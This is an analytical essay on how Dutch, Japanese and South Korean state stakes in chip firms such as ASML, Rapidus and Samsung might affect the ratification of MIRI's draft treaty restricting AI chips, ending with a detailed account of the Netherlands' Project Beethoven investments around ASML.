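# Government stakes in chip firms and votes on an AI treaty: the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

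## Chips, chipmaking machines and what an AI agreement might restrict

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are home to companies that make advanced computer chips or the machines that produce them. All three governments have supported these companies with public money. The Netherlands has invested in the region around ASML's headquarters, Japan has provided subsidies and taken a shareholding, and South Korea has relied mainly on tax credits. The largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on these chips. Some researchers who think advanced AI could wipe out humanity have proposed an international agreement to hold back its development, partly by controlling the supply of chips.

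Such an agreement would bind these three states only if they ratified it after signing, which usually requires parliament's approval. A government that loses money when a chip firm does badly has a reason to refuse. Any estimate of how much this would influence its decision is an inference, because no treaty restricting AI chips exists and no parliament has voted on one.

One draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone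 can build it safely. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist, and they call many of their numbers guesses. But the rules on chips and chipmaking machines are precise enough to work out which firms they would affect.

### From design to finished processor

An AI chip starts as a design, most often by the American company Nvidia, which has no chip factories of its own. Nvidia sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. Scher and colleagues put its share of the market for the most advanced AI processors at around 90 percent.

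The foundry builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating, develop the coating like a photograph, and etch the pattern into the material beneath. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

Lithography is the step that projects the pattern, and the Dutch firm ASML dominates it. ASML sells two generations of lithography machines. The older uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon sell DUV machines too. The newer uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength and so prints finer circuits. Only ASML makes EUV machines. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, supplies machines for the steps before and after lithography. Some coat the wafer and develop it after exposure, and others deposit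 films, etch and clean. Nearly every EUV machine in a chip factory works alongside a Tokyo Electron coater.

Samsung of South Korea, which also makes memory chips, runs a foundry business like TSMC's. Rapidus, which a group of Japanese companies started in 2022 with government backing, hopes to do the same work. It has built a plant on the northern island of Hokkaido and plans to begin mass production in 2027, but it has yet to show that it can make advanced chips in volume.

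AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because a fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. HBM consists of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In the last major step, packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and several memory stacks on a shared base, so that data travels only millimetres. TSMC does much of this packaging itself.

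A handful of firms therefore carry out steps in chipmaking that outsiders cannot easily copy. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft, argues in an essay on states outside the agreement that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. China is trying to reproduce each step and already makes some notable AI chips, which is one reason the proposal needs China to join.

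### Four kinds of restriction

A state is a party to a treaty if it is bound by it, and otherwise a non-party. A treaty could interfere with the chip supply chain in four ways.

| Restriction | What it does | Place in the draft | Firms it reaches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-party sales ban | Stops sales of AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties | Article VI | Any firm with customers in a non-party |
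| Machine licensing | Requires permission to sell a chipmaking machine, even from one party to another | Article VI | ASML and Tokyo Electron as sellers; TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and Rapidus as buyers |
| Output or location cap | Limits how many AI chips factories make, or where owners may keep them | Articles V and VI | TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix; Rapidus if it wins AI customers |
| Production halt | Stops the making of new AI chips | Article VI for single factories; the commentary for all | Foundries and memory makers, then their machine suppliers |

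Article VI, on chip production, requires monitoring of factories from fabrication onward, including memory and packaging. A new Coalition Technical Body would authorise and track sales. It would sit below an Executive Council that decides by consensus and whose only initial members are the United States and China.

The ban on sales to non-parties is, strictly, a presumption of denial, and it covers AI chips and the machines that make them. A looser rule applies to other advanced chips, meaning those made on a 28-nanometre process or better. Firms need authorisation to sell these to a non-party, but Article VI contains no presumption of denial for them, and they can be traded freely between parties. High-bandwidth memory is not itself an AI processor, so on a literal reading a stack sold on its own would fall under the looser rule, unless an annex, not yet written, moved it to the stricter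 one.

How much the ban would affect chip firms' sales depends on which countries stay out of the treaty. China is a founding party in this draft, so the ban would not apply to a sale by ASML or SK hynix to a Chinese customer, because both sides would be in party countries. If the United States and its allies made a treaty without China, the same clause would close one of these firms' largest markets.

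Machine licensing would matter to ASML and Tokyo Electron even if every country joined. Under Article VI, chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval, but each transfer of a chipmaking machine needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer diverts the machine or leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly because an AI chip lasts a few years, whereas a machine adds capacity for many. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. In practice, Washington and Beijing could each veto the sale of an ASML machine to Samsung. The Dutch government could still refuse an export licence, but it could not override either veto.

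It is also hard to decide which machines to restrict. Article VI leaves trade between parties unrestricted for machines that make advanced chips other than AI chips, but the same EUV machine can print both phone processors and AI processors. Scher and colleagues answer that finished AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory capacity and specialised circuits. That is a fair point about chips, but it doesn't help to classify the machines. They leave the full equipment list to an annex, which would matter a great deal to ASML. Article VI does not mention servicing, meaning the spare parts, software updates and repairs that keep a chipmaking machine working after its sale.

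The Executive Council may, but need not, cap the number of AI chips produced worldwide each year, leaving room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". The cap is meant to prevent a stockpile that would let a state leave the agreement and build superintelligence quickly. The article has no figure for the cap and no rule for dividing it between countries. This seems most awkward for Japan, because Rapidus would have almost no past production to cite if the Council used that to set quotas.

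Article V limits where chips may be held. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement entering into force. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, such as running existing AI models. Firms and states would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval before moving AI chips, at home or abroad. These rules apply to buyers of chips, so they would affect chipmakers only if buyers then ordered less.

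Under Article VI, a factory where monitoring is not feasible must stop making AI chips until the technical body is satisfied. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues also discuss a ban on all new AI chips, in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. They do not prefer this, because the world would lose any benefits those chips could have brought. Inspectors would also still have to visit factories to check that they were not making AI chips.

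Two other provisions in the draft would affect the same firms. Article VIII restricts research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of fabricating AI-relevant chips, and the agreement's research division would classify each activity as either prohibited or allowed under supervision. Companies like ASML and Rapidus depend on offering next-generation manufacturing, so this could matter to them as much as any rule on sales. Article XV requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, to hand over its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. For South Korea, that would mean the factories of Samsung and SK hynix, so its parliament, like any other with such assets at stake, would have to treat ratification as nearly irreversible.

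### Entry into force, costs and leverage

Treaties usually specify how many countries, or which ones, must ratify them before they take effect. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 listed states, and it has never taken effect. The MIRI draft mentions its entry into force, but no article sets the conditions for it. It is therefore unclear from the text whether a refusal by the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea would block the agreement or only leave that country outside it.

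A country that stayed outside the agreement would face pressure to join. Under Article I, only parties may own AI chips, and the means of making them, where these could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, and they mention economic sanctions for those that need a stronger push. The coalition would also be under pressure to bring the Netherlands in, because it would otherwise lack control over the only source of EUV machines.

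The draft does not estimate what the agreement would cost industry, though its introduction concedes that the agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets". An appendix suggests that governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for those who move chips into monitored sites. It proposes nothing comparable for the firms that make chips or chipmaking machines, whose losses would also reach the governments that hold stakes in them.

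In its essay on non-parties, the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that firms bearing the costs of compliance could lose business to less cautious competitors abroad, and would then have an incentive to lobby their governments against joining. The team treats the firm and the government as separate actors. It does not consider a government that owns shares in the firm, or one that has promised voters jobs at a particular plant.

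Scher and colleagues expect that the Executive Council may admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The technical team's essay lists Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players because they control crucial links in the supply chain. Japan is not on that list, and South Korea comes up only as the home of two memory firms. Because most states do not recognise Taiwan, the draft would have it declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material.

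A supplier state may hope for a seat on the Council, but no article guarantees one. Once the agreement is in force, changing its governance requires an amendment, which the Council adopts by consensus. The other parties may recommend amendments but cannot vote on them. The Dutch, Japanese or South Korean parliament would thus be approving a text that the United States and China could later rewrite between them. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a halt, has an earlier version that was better for middle-sized states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has a council of 15, ten of them elected, and an amendment fails if any party votes against it. It also has no annual cap on chip output. A supplier state that wanted terms like these would do best to demand them before ratifying, while the other states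 still valued its consent.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from agreeing on a text of this kind. Today's limits on chip sales are national export controls, laws that require a government licence to export certain goods. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen in November and, according to the US Treasury secretary, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also warned there that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact",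 but none of the four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) concerns chips.

A chip treaty would go through a different approval process in each of the three countries. In the Netherlands both chambers of parliament must approve a treaty, but approval is automatic unless either chamber, or a fifth of the members of either, asks for an express decision within 30 days. In Japan the cabinet concludes treaties and the Diet, the national parliament, must approve them. If its two houses cannot agree, the lower house's decision stands. In South Korea the president ratifies treaties but needs the National Assembly's consent for any that restrict sovereignty, impose an important financial burden or require legislation. An agreement that put Samsung's factories under foreign inspection would almost certainly need that consent.

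## What it means for a government to have a stake in a chip firm

A government has a stake in a firm if it loses money, control or votes when that particular firm does badly. Owning shares is the obvious case, but the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments have tied themselves to chip firms in other ways too. Most of these firms are national champions, firms that a government supports because it regards their success as a national interest.

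### Five kinds of stake

| Kind of stake | Who loses if sales fall | Who controls the firm | Can the state withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and veto rights | The treasury, in proportion to its shares | Shareholders by vote; a veto holder can block some decisions | Yes, if it finds a buyer |
| Cash subsidies with conditions | The treasury, if the promised plant comes late or never | Managers, within the conditions | Only from payments it has not yet made |
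| Tax credits | The treasury, which gave up tax in return for investment | Managers | Yes for future spending, no for past spending |
| Public investment around the firm's site | Local and national government, and residents | Managers | It can stop building, but it cannot take back a road |
| Dependence on the firm's taxes, jobs and exports | The treasury, workers, suppliers and local politicians | Managers | Only slowly, as other industries grow |

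Shares normally carry votes in proportion to their number. A golden share lets its holder veto certain company decisions, however few votes the holder has. A government with a golden share could stop a firm from selling a factory to a foreign buyer, but it could not make the firm build one. Japan's stake in Rapidus includes a golden share.

A government can own shares in a company without controlling it. In August 2025 the United States government bought 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, or 9.9 percent of the company, according to PBS's *What economic and policy experts think about the U.S. government's stake*. The purchase made the government Intel's largest shareholder, but S&P Global reported that it took no seat on the board and no special rights to information. It also agreed to vote with the board, with limited exceptions, according to Washington Technology's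 *The government's 'passive' Intel stake heightens their commitment to each other* (2025).

The government paid for the shares with $8.9 billion that it had already promised Intel in grants, mostly under a 2022 law to subsidise American chipmaking. Michigan Public (2025) described this as converting grants into equity. The grants had already given the government a stake in Intel, because it stood to lose the factories it was paying for. As a shareholder, it also loses money when the share price falls. A 10 percent drop from the purchase price would cost it about $890 million on paper.

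A subsidy usually comes with conditions, such as a date by which the plant must open or a number of people it must employ. If the firm doesn't meet them, the state may be able to demand its money back. That protection would be weakest if an AI treaty caused the firm to miss its conditions, because the firm would be short of cash and could argue that the government had caused the failure by ratifying the treaty.

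An investment tax credit reduces a firm's tax bill by a set percentage of what it spends on plant or research. With a 20 percent credit, a firm that spends $5 billion on a factory pays $1 billion less tax. South Korea's K-Chips Act offers credits of this type. If an agreement led a firm to cancel its next factory, the treasury would save the credit on that factory. It would lose tax revenue from factories for which it had already granted credits, because they would earn less taxable profit.

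Tesla's factory in the German state of Brandenburg, which opened in 2022, is an example of the last two kinds. The political scientist Hans Blokland writes in *Politics is no Match for Business* that the site required access roads, a water supply, housing, schools, and a railway station two kilometres from the old one. Other firms and residents can use most of these, so a government that builds them keeps something of value if the firm shrinks. The Netherlands' Project Beethoven is public investment of this kind in ASML's home region.

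Brandenburg also came to depend on the firm. Tesla planned to employ 12,000 people at first and perhaps 40,000 eventually, in a state with two and a half million inhabitants. A stake like that may matter more to politicians than a shareholding, because a factory closure puts constituents out of work, while a fall in the value of the state's shares only shows up in its accounts. Yet no parliament votes to acquire such a stake, and it doesn't appear in any budget.

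### Lobbying, regulatory capture and growth

A stake is different from lobbying, in which a firm tries to persuade the government. A government with a stake would bear its loss even if the firm never contacted a minister, and a firm can lobby hard in a country that has no stake in it. Firms also sometimes lobby in favour of treaties. *Lobbying for Globalization* (Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti, 2022) used American disclosure reports and found that large international firms did most of the lobbying on free trade agreements, and that they supported them. Those firms expected to gain from the agreements, whereas most chip firms could not expect to gain from a treaty that limited their sales.

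A government can have a stake in a chip firm without regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. A finance minister who opposes an AI agreement because it would reduce tax revenue may be faithfully protecting public finances.

Every government also wants economic growth, but that is different from having a stake in a particular firm. Suppose the firm lost half its business to another company of the same size in the same country. A government that owned shares in the first firm, or had built a railway station outside its gates, would mind, whereas one that cared only about growth hardly would.

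### The treasury's loss

The part of the stake that shows up in public accounts fits into a short formula:

**Treasury's loss = (tax rate × lost profit) + (ownership share × lost firm value) + aid that no longer yields what it paid for**

Lost profit here means the pre-tax profit the firm would lose because of the agreement, summed over all the years affected and expressed in today's money. The firm's value falls by the after-tax amount, which is what its shareholders lose.

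A hypothetical firm would lose $4 billion in profit under an agreement. The state taxes its profit at 25 percent, owns 20 percent of its shares, and has given $2 billion towards a plant that would then reach only three quarters of its planned size.

- Tax: 25 percent of $4 billion is $1 billion.
- Shares: the firm's value falls by the remaining $3 billion, and 20 percent of that is $0.6 billion.
- Aid: a quarter of $2 billion is $0.5 billion.

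The treasury loses $2.1 billion in all, and the other shareholders lose $2.4 billion. The state would still have lost the $1 billion in tax if it had never bought shares or given aid, so in this example the shares and aid roughly double the treasury's loss.

Refusing the treaty does not bring back aid that the government has already spent. It can only save the benefits the aid was meant to buy. The third term, for aid, should count those benefits except future tax revenue, which is already in the first term. The remaining benefits, such as a domestic supply of chips in a crisis, have no market price.

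The formula also leaves out lost wages, the income tax on them, and votes. It counts only the agreement's costs, so it would omit the benefit if the agreement prevented a disaster.

### Why a government might give the loss weight

A loss of $2.1 billion affects ratification only if the people deciding whether to ratify care about the loss. Political scientists and economists have given three explanations for why they would.

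Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a "privileged position" among interest groups. On Blokland's reading, managers settle questions that affect everyone, such as where to build, which technology to use and how to organise the work, and consumers can only decline to buy the result. Governments must care about jobs, prices and growth, which depend on these decisions, but they cannot order private firms to invest, so they have to offer inducements.

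Lindblom went further in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison". In *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, the philosopher Colin Farrelly (2007) summarises the argument that many reforms bring on their own punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, employers would cut jobs or move abroad, each looking after its own business without any need to conspire. Politicians foresee this and don't propose the reform. Farrelly adds that the market represses change without stopping it completely, and thinks a government should press on with a reform where the likely benefits exceed the likely punishment.

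This only partly supports the argument about chip firms. It explains why the Dutch government would worry about ASML even if it had never spent public money on the region. But if a firm's size is enough to make a government reluctant, public money may add little to that reluctance. Some of the punishment also depends on firms being able to move elsewhere. If nearly every country joined an agreement, a chipmaker would have few places to move to, although it could still cancel its investments.

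The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman put the competition between industries and voters into an equation. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, modelled a government that sets trade policy while interest groups offer it political contributions. In *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (1995) they write the government's objective in a form that comes to this:

**G = C + aW**

Politicians try to make G as large as possible. C is the sum of contributions from all organised industries, and W is the welfare of the average voter. The weight *a* is how much politicians value a dollar of social welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If *a* is zero, they consider only contributions when setting policy, and the larger *a* is, the less contributions matter. Politicians want contributions because these pay for advertising and sometimes enrich them personally. They care about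 welfare because voters who are better off are more likely to re-elect them.

*The Politics of Free Trade Agreements* (1993) applies the same objective to accepting or rejecting an agreement, a choice closer to ratification. Each lobby offers a contribution for the outcome it prefers, but never more than it stands to gain. The government endorses the agreement if C + aW is at least as high with it as without it.

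Suppose the invented firm has only private shareholders, who would lose $3 billion, and nobody lobbies on the other side. The firm could then block the agreement if *a* times the agreement's net benefit to the country is less than $3 billion. It could block an agreement worth up to $3 billion if *a* is 1, but only up to $300 million if *a* is 10.

Goldberg and Maggi, in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, estimated *a* by fitting the model to American trade protection in 1983. Their estimates imply that the government valued welfare between 50 and 88 times as highly as contributions. At a weight of 50, the invented firm could defeat only an agreement whose net benefit was below $60 million, and at 88 the limit falls to $34 million. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, question how much the standard tests of the model prove, and American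 trade protection in 1983 differs greatly from an AI treaty. Still, the estimate suggests that a firm could not simply buy the rejection of an agreement that politicians believed was good for the country.

They might not believe that. The benefit of an AI agreement is a reduced chance of a catastrophe that many people doubt, whereas the cost to a chip firm would appear in its next annual report. A legislator who thought the danger imaginary would think the agreement lowered W. A high *a* would then be a reason to vote against it, even without contributions.

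Grossman and Helpman's model has no separate term for the state's own losses. Its W includes profits, whoever receives them, so if a government buys shares from its own citizens, the country's total loss stays the same. A shareholding changes the result if foreigners would otherwise have borne the loss, or if ministers mind a budget gap more than an equal loss to private investors. The second condition seems likely, since ministers have to explain the gap to parliament, but it is an addition to the model and the estimates of *a* do not test it.

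Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale*, points out that Grossman and Helpman's original model also leaves out the legislature. In the United States, the executive initiates trade policy and Congress then decides whether to ratify it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, treats ratification as the second level of a two-level game. At the first level, governments bargain with each other. At the second, each government's domestic constituents decide whether to accept the result. They can only say yes or no, because any change would reopen the bargaining.

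Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win at the second level the "win-set". A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose other countries insist on an AI agreement that cuts chip sales by at least 40 percent, and the Dutch parliament would accept a cut of up to 60 percent. Any cut between 40 and 60 percent would then be acceptable to both sides. If a larger stake in ASML lowered the Dutch limit to 50 percent, a deal would still be possible, but it would be milder. If the limit fell to 30 percent, no agreement could pass.

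A stake could therefore weaken an agreement instead of preventing ratification. It could even help the Dutch negotiators, since a small win-set (few agreements that parliament would ratify) is a bargaining advantage. A minister who can truthfully say that parliament would never accept a ban on servicing ASML's machines has a good chance of getting that ban removed.

According to Putnam, the size of a win-set depends partly on how much constituents would lose without an agreement. The less they would lose, the fewer deals they will accept. People in small, open economies usually have more to lose from a failure to cooperate, so he expects them to give international agreements more general support than Americans do. This would favour ratification in the Netherlands and probably in South Korea. But he also expects the most affected groups to have special influence when costs are concentrated,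 and an AI agreement would concentrate its costs on a few firms and the towns around them.

Putnam counts as ratification any domestic decision that an agreement needs in order to work, not only a vote, so a trade union that refuses to go along with an austerity programme can defeat it just as a parliament can. He also objects to treating a government as if everyone in it wanted the same thing. In 1978 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed at a summit in Bonn to stimulate the economy by 1 percent of national product. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant, but he and officials in the chancellery privately wanted the policy, and he used foreign pressure to overcome the finance ministry and the central bank. A chip agreement could divide a government in the same way, with the ministry that holds the shares opposing it and the foreign ministry welcoming the pressure to sign.

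### The argument in four premises

With these pieces, the argument that a stake makes ratification less likely runs as follows:

1. The agreement would cut the firm's earnings below what they would be if the country stayed out.
2. The state or its voters would bear part of that loss.
3. The people who decide on ratification would give that loss weight.
4. Nothing would offset it.

Therefore ratification becomes less likely than it would have been without the stake.

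The first premise compares joining the treaty with staying out, which might be costly too. A country that refused to join could face sanctions, or its firms could lose customers in the countries that had joined. Also, not every restriction would reduce profits. A worldwide cap on AI chip output could push up the chips' price and leave a memory maker with higher profits on fewer sales, much as oil producers earn more by pumping less. ASML would not benefit, because chipmakers under a cap would need fewer of its machines.

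The second premise is true to some extent of any state that taxes a profitable firm. How much a state would lose beyond tax revenue depends on the kind of stake it has and on who else owns the firm. Foreign shareholders would bear much of the loss but have no vote in parliament.

The third is the hardest to establish, because a government rarely records how much a loss counted in its decision. Another difficulty is that governments put money into firms they already consider vital. If a government later refused to ratify the treaty, its belief in the firm's importance might explain both the investment and the refusal, and the stake itself might have made no difference.

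Read strictly, the fourth premise is stronger than it needs to be, since the conclusion follows as long as the offset is smaller than the loss. Other countries could provide an offset, though. Putnam recalls that the Carter administration promised public works projects to win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal Treaty, and argues that such payments should go wherever they change votes, whatever their value to the nation as a whole. Lindblom likewise thought that governments could buy off business opposition to regulation. For a chip agreement, the offset might be guaranteed orders for the firm or new employers for its region.

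The conclusion is only comparative, so even if all four premises are true, a parliament might still ratify the treaty by a wide margin because it fears the technology more than it values the firm.

### When the state is the owner

The best objection to the argument is that ownership gives a state the means to restrain a firm, so a state might find its own firm easier to restrain than a private one. A private chipmaker facing a limit on its sales can sue, lobby legislators, threaten to move its headquarters, or comply as slowly as the law allows. A state that owns most of the shares can appoint directors who will obey. It can also accept years without dividends and use taxes or borrowing to cover the firm's losses, which private shareholders would not do.

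Both formal theories partly support this. In Grossman and Helpman's model, a lobby pays no more than its members stand to lose. If the state buys 20 percent of the invented firm, the private owners' loss falls from $3 billion to $2.4 billion, and the most they would pay to block the agreement falls by the same amount. Putnam holds that leaders who depend less on domestic groups have larger win-sets, and a government that runs its own chip firm has one fewer powerful group to satisfy.

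But the objection holds only if the government controls the firm, and most stakes do not give it control. A state that gives a firm tax credits, builds local roads for it or depends on its jobs shares in the loss if the firm does badly, but has no vote on its board. A small shareholding may give the state little more control, as the Intel terms show. Even a controlling owner may have to consider the other shareholders, who did not buy their shares to serve foreign policy. InnovationAus' *Investor concern Intel deal kicks off era of US industrial policy* quotes Robert McCormick, who directs an association of large American investors, warning of a conflict between "what's right for the company and what's right for the country".

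A government also needs ownership less than the objection implies, because it can already restrain a private firm by law, for example by refusing an export licence. Ownership mainly makes enforcement easier, because managers cooperate and the government has better information about the firm. That matters most after a country has ratified the treaty. When parliament votes, members know that the firm will obey and that the treasury will lose money as a result. The objection is therefore most persuasive where the state has full control and the loss is small relative to the national budget.

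## The Netherlands: public investment in ASML's home region

The Dutch government has supported ASML mostly by investing in roads, homes and technical training. ASML is headquartered in Veldhoven, just outside Eindhoven, in Brainport, a region of 21 municipalities and just over 800,000 people. In March 2024 the cabinet announced Project Beethoven, a €2.51 billion programme to help the chip industry grow in the Netherlands, especially in Brainport. The national government pays most of it, and local governments and companies pay the rest.

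### How Project Beethoven arose

In January 2024 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told a Dutch newspaper that the company could expand in the Netherlands or elsewhere. The cabinet cited the remark two months later in its letter announcing the programme, published by the Eerste Kamer (the Dutch Senate) as *Innovatiebeleid* (2024). By then Wennink had also complained publicly about plans to end a tax break for skilled migrants, which would have made it harder for ASML to hire. The company also said the government had invested too little in the region's motorways, housing and power grid, according to Reuters' *Dutch will spend $2.7 billion on improving infrastructure to keep ASML*.

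More than a dozen other large Dutch firms told Reuters that month that they were considering moving operations abroad. Populist parties had made large gains in the November 2023 election, and many of the firms thought parliament was passing measures without considering their long-term effects.

In 2018 the Dutch government broke a promise to scrap a tax on dividends, and Shell and Unilever, two of the country's largest companies, later moved their headquarters to London. Officials prepared Beethoven in great secrecy to prevent further departures, according to *Cabinet invests 450 million euros in technical talent for Eindhoven region*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology.

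ASML told Reuters that it was deciding where to expand, not whether to leave. The cabinet was therefore trying to attract new factories, though it also worried about losing the headquarters.

Members of parliament also wanted action. Zeedijk's motion of 12 March 2024, *Motie van het lid Zeedijk c.s* (2024), noted that many people in the region depended directly or indirectly on ASML for their living, but that the company's growth also put a heavy strain on their surroundings. The programme is meant to address both.

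### Who pays for what

| Purpose (millions of euros, to 2030) | National government | Region and companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, rail, buses and cycle routes | 718 | 340 | 1,058 |
| Technical training | 450 | at least 225 | 675 |
| Housing | 212.5 | 212.5 | 425 |
| Technology lessons in schools | 352 | none | 352 |
| Electricity grid | a study | none | no sum |
| **Total** | **1,732.5** | **777.5** | **2,510** |

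The €2.51 billion total includes €352 million for Techkwadraat, a programme that brings technology into primary and secondary schools. Of that, €206 million was still conditional in March 2024. So part of the money described as keeping ASML in the country will pay for school lessons, and it might have been spent even if ASML had not complained.

The €450 million for training also includes the ordinary funding and student finance that any extra students would receive. From 2031 the government plans to spend a further €80.5 million a year on training, with no end date. About €1.28 billion of its contribution up to 2030 comes from the National Growth Fund, which pays for projects meant to raise the country's future income.

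Reuters reported that the money would improve the electric grid, among other things. In its letter, the cabinet promised only to study the region's grid and help find solutions for the most urgent cases. The lack of a commitment to improve the grid has since caused trouble.

The economics minister, Micky Adriaansens, wrote in reply to a member of parliament that the agreement between the state and the region set no fixed share for companies to pay and left the region to decide it (Zeedijk and Adriaansens, 2024, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Under an earlier package, companies had paid a third of the regional contribution to transport and housing. The same share would have been about €184 million this time. Adriaansens agreed that a profitable industry should make a significant contribution.

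The housing money consists of about €245 million to speed up the building of 17,000 extra homes and 2,280 student units, and €180 million for works such as greenery and water management on two large sites. The government does not require repayment when the homes are sold.

Later in 2024 a new cabinet divided the training money among four regions. Eindhoven received €275 million, Twente €72 million, Delft €43 million and Groningen €29 million, according to Cursor's *Eindhoven receives 275 million euros for chip eduction*. The four amounts total €419 million of the €450 million. The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it divided the money according to the chip industry's demand for staff. Eindhoven's share is consistent with this, since it got 66 percent of the €419 million and needed 68 percent of the extra technical workers (26,000 of 38,000).

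### What has changed by late 2026

A progress letter to parliament dated 18 November 2026 still puts the total at €2.51 billion up to 2030 (1848.nl, *Voortgang Convenant Beethoven*, 2026).

ASML (2025) gives a larger figure of more than €4.5 billion for all the joint investment programmes in the region, which include social programmes and facilities for education, sport and culture. The total probably also includes a €1.6 billion package for transport and housing from 2022, since that package and Beethoven together come to €4.1 billion.

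Most of this is public money. By ASML's account, the national government pays roughly two-thirds, or about €3 billion, and the province, the municipalities and companies pay the remainder. Fifty companies have joined a fund that will contribute €219 million over 12 years. In December 2025, ASML promised another €93 million for Beethoven's transport projects, including cycle paths and an underground bus station. Together these come to €312 million, around 7 percent of the total. ASML has also paid for affordable housing and training programmes, so the companies' share may be somewhat higher.

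In October 2026 the cabinet confirmed €635 million for the region's railways and roads, and the province and the city of Eindhoven added €105 million. This carries out existing agreements and adds no new money, according to Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Aangekondigd investeringspakket Rijk maakt verdere investeringen in infrastructuur Brainportregio mogelijk* (2026). But the cabinet confirmed it while the national funds for transport and water were about €80 billion short and it was choosing which projects to keep. A member of the provincial executive said Brainport was one of the few regions with good news that day. This is some evidence that the government will protect its investment around ASML when it has to cut elsewhere.

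Progress on training and housing has been slower. In November 2024 the cabinet awarded €80.9 million to attract new students in 2025 and 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Innovatiebeleid* (2025). According to Metropoolregio Eindhoven's *Terugkoppeling BO Brainport 27 mei 2026* (2026), ministers told the region in May 2026 that plenty of money remained in its housing subsidy. The region was disappointed that the spring budget contained nothing for school buildings.

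Grid congestion could block much of the housing plan. Since 1 July 2026, the regional grid operator, Enexis, has put all new connection requests on a waiting list in parts of eight municipalities, including Eindhoven and Veldhoven. Without further measures, about 20,000 homes planned through 2030 may get no connection, according to Metropoolregio Eindhoven's *Voortgang regionale aanpak netcongestie* (2026). That is more than the 17,000 extra homes Beethoven was supposed to deliver. The state, the region and the grid operators have been working on a crisis plan.

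### What the government got in return

On the day it announced the programme, the cabinet sent ASML a letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Investeringen in ondernemingsklimaat microchipsector* (2024), expressing the "hope and expectation" that the company would expand in the Netherlands and keep its legal seat, tax residence and actual headquarters there. The cabinet did not ask for shares or a veto over company decisions, and the letter sets no penalty if ASML does not meet these expectations. ASML also did not sign the agreement between the state and the region. Adriaansens saw no need for companies to sign because the agreement only set out what the governments would do and pay.

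The United States got nearly 10 percent of Intel in return for its grants. The Dutch government could hardly have asked for a similar stake, because Beethoven gives ASML no grant to convert into shares. In *Project Beethoven*, a commentary for a policy institute at Bocconi University, Houtzager (2024) notes that the European Union heavily regulates direct subsidies to companies and argues that spending on infrastructure achieves a comparable result. That seems right for the industry's growth but not for control, since building a road gives the government no say in how ASML uses it.

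The government kept one safeguard. In an English summary, the Government of the Netherlands states that it based the programme on the industry's investment plans at the time and would adjust its commitment if those plans changed. If ASML built less, the government could spend less, though it could not recover what it had already spent.

ASML gained regular access to ministers. The letter provided for talks with the company about export controls every two weeks with officials, every month with senior officials and every three months at the political level, plus emergency meetings. The political meetings are partly for setting strategy. If negotiators proposed an AI agreement that restricted chipmaking machines, ASML could use these meetings to object well before parliament saw a text.

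### The new campus

ASML eventually chose to expand at home, and on 8 September 2026 it began building a second campus, Brainport Industries Campus North, on the edge of Eindhoven. The site could in time hold 20,000 workplaces, compared with a worldwide workforce of more than 44,500, according to Hsiao (2026), *ASML chooses Netherlands for major expansion after warning it could build abroad*.

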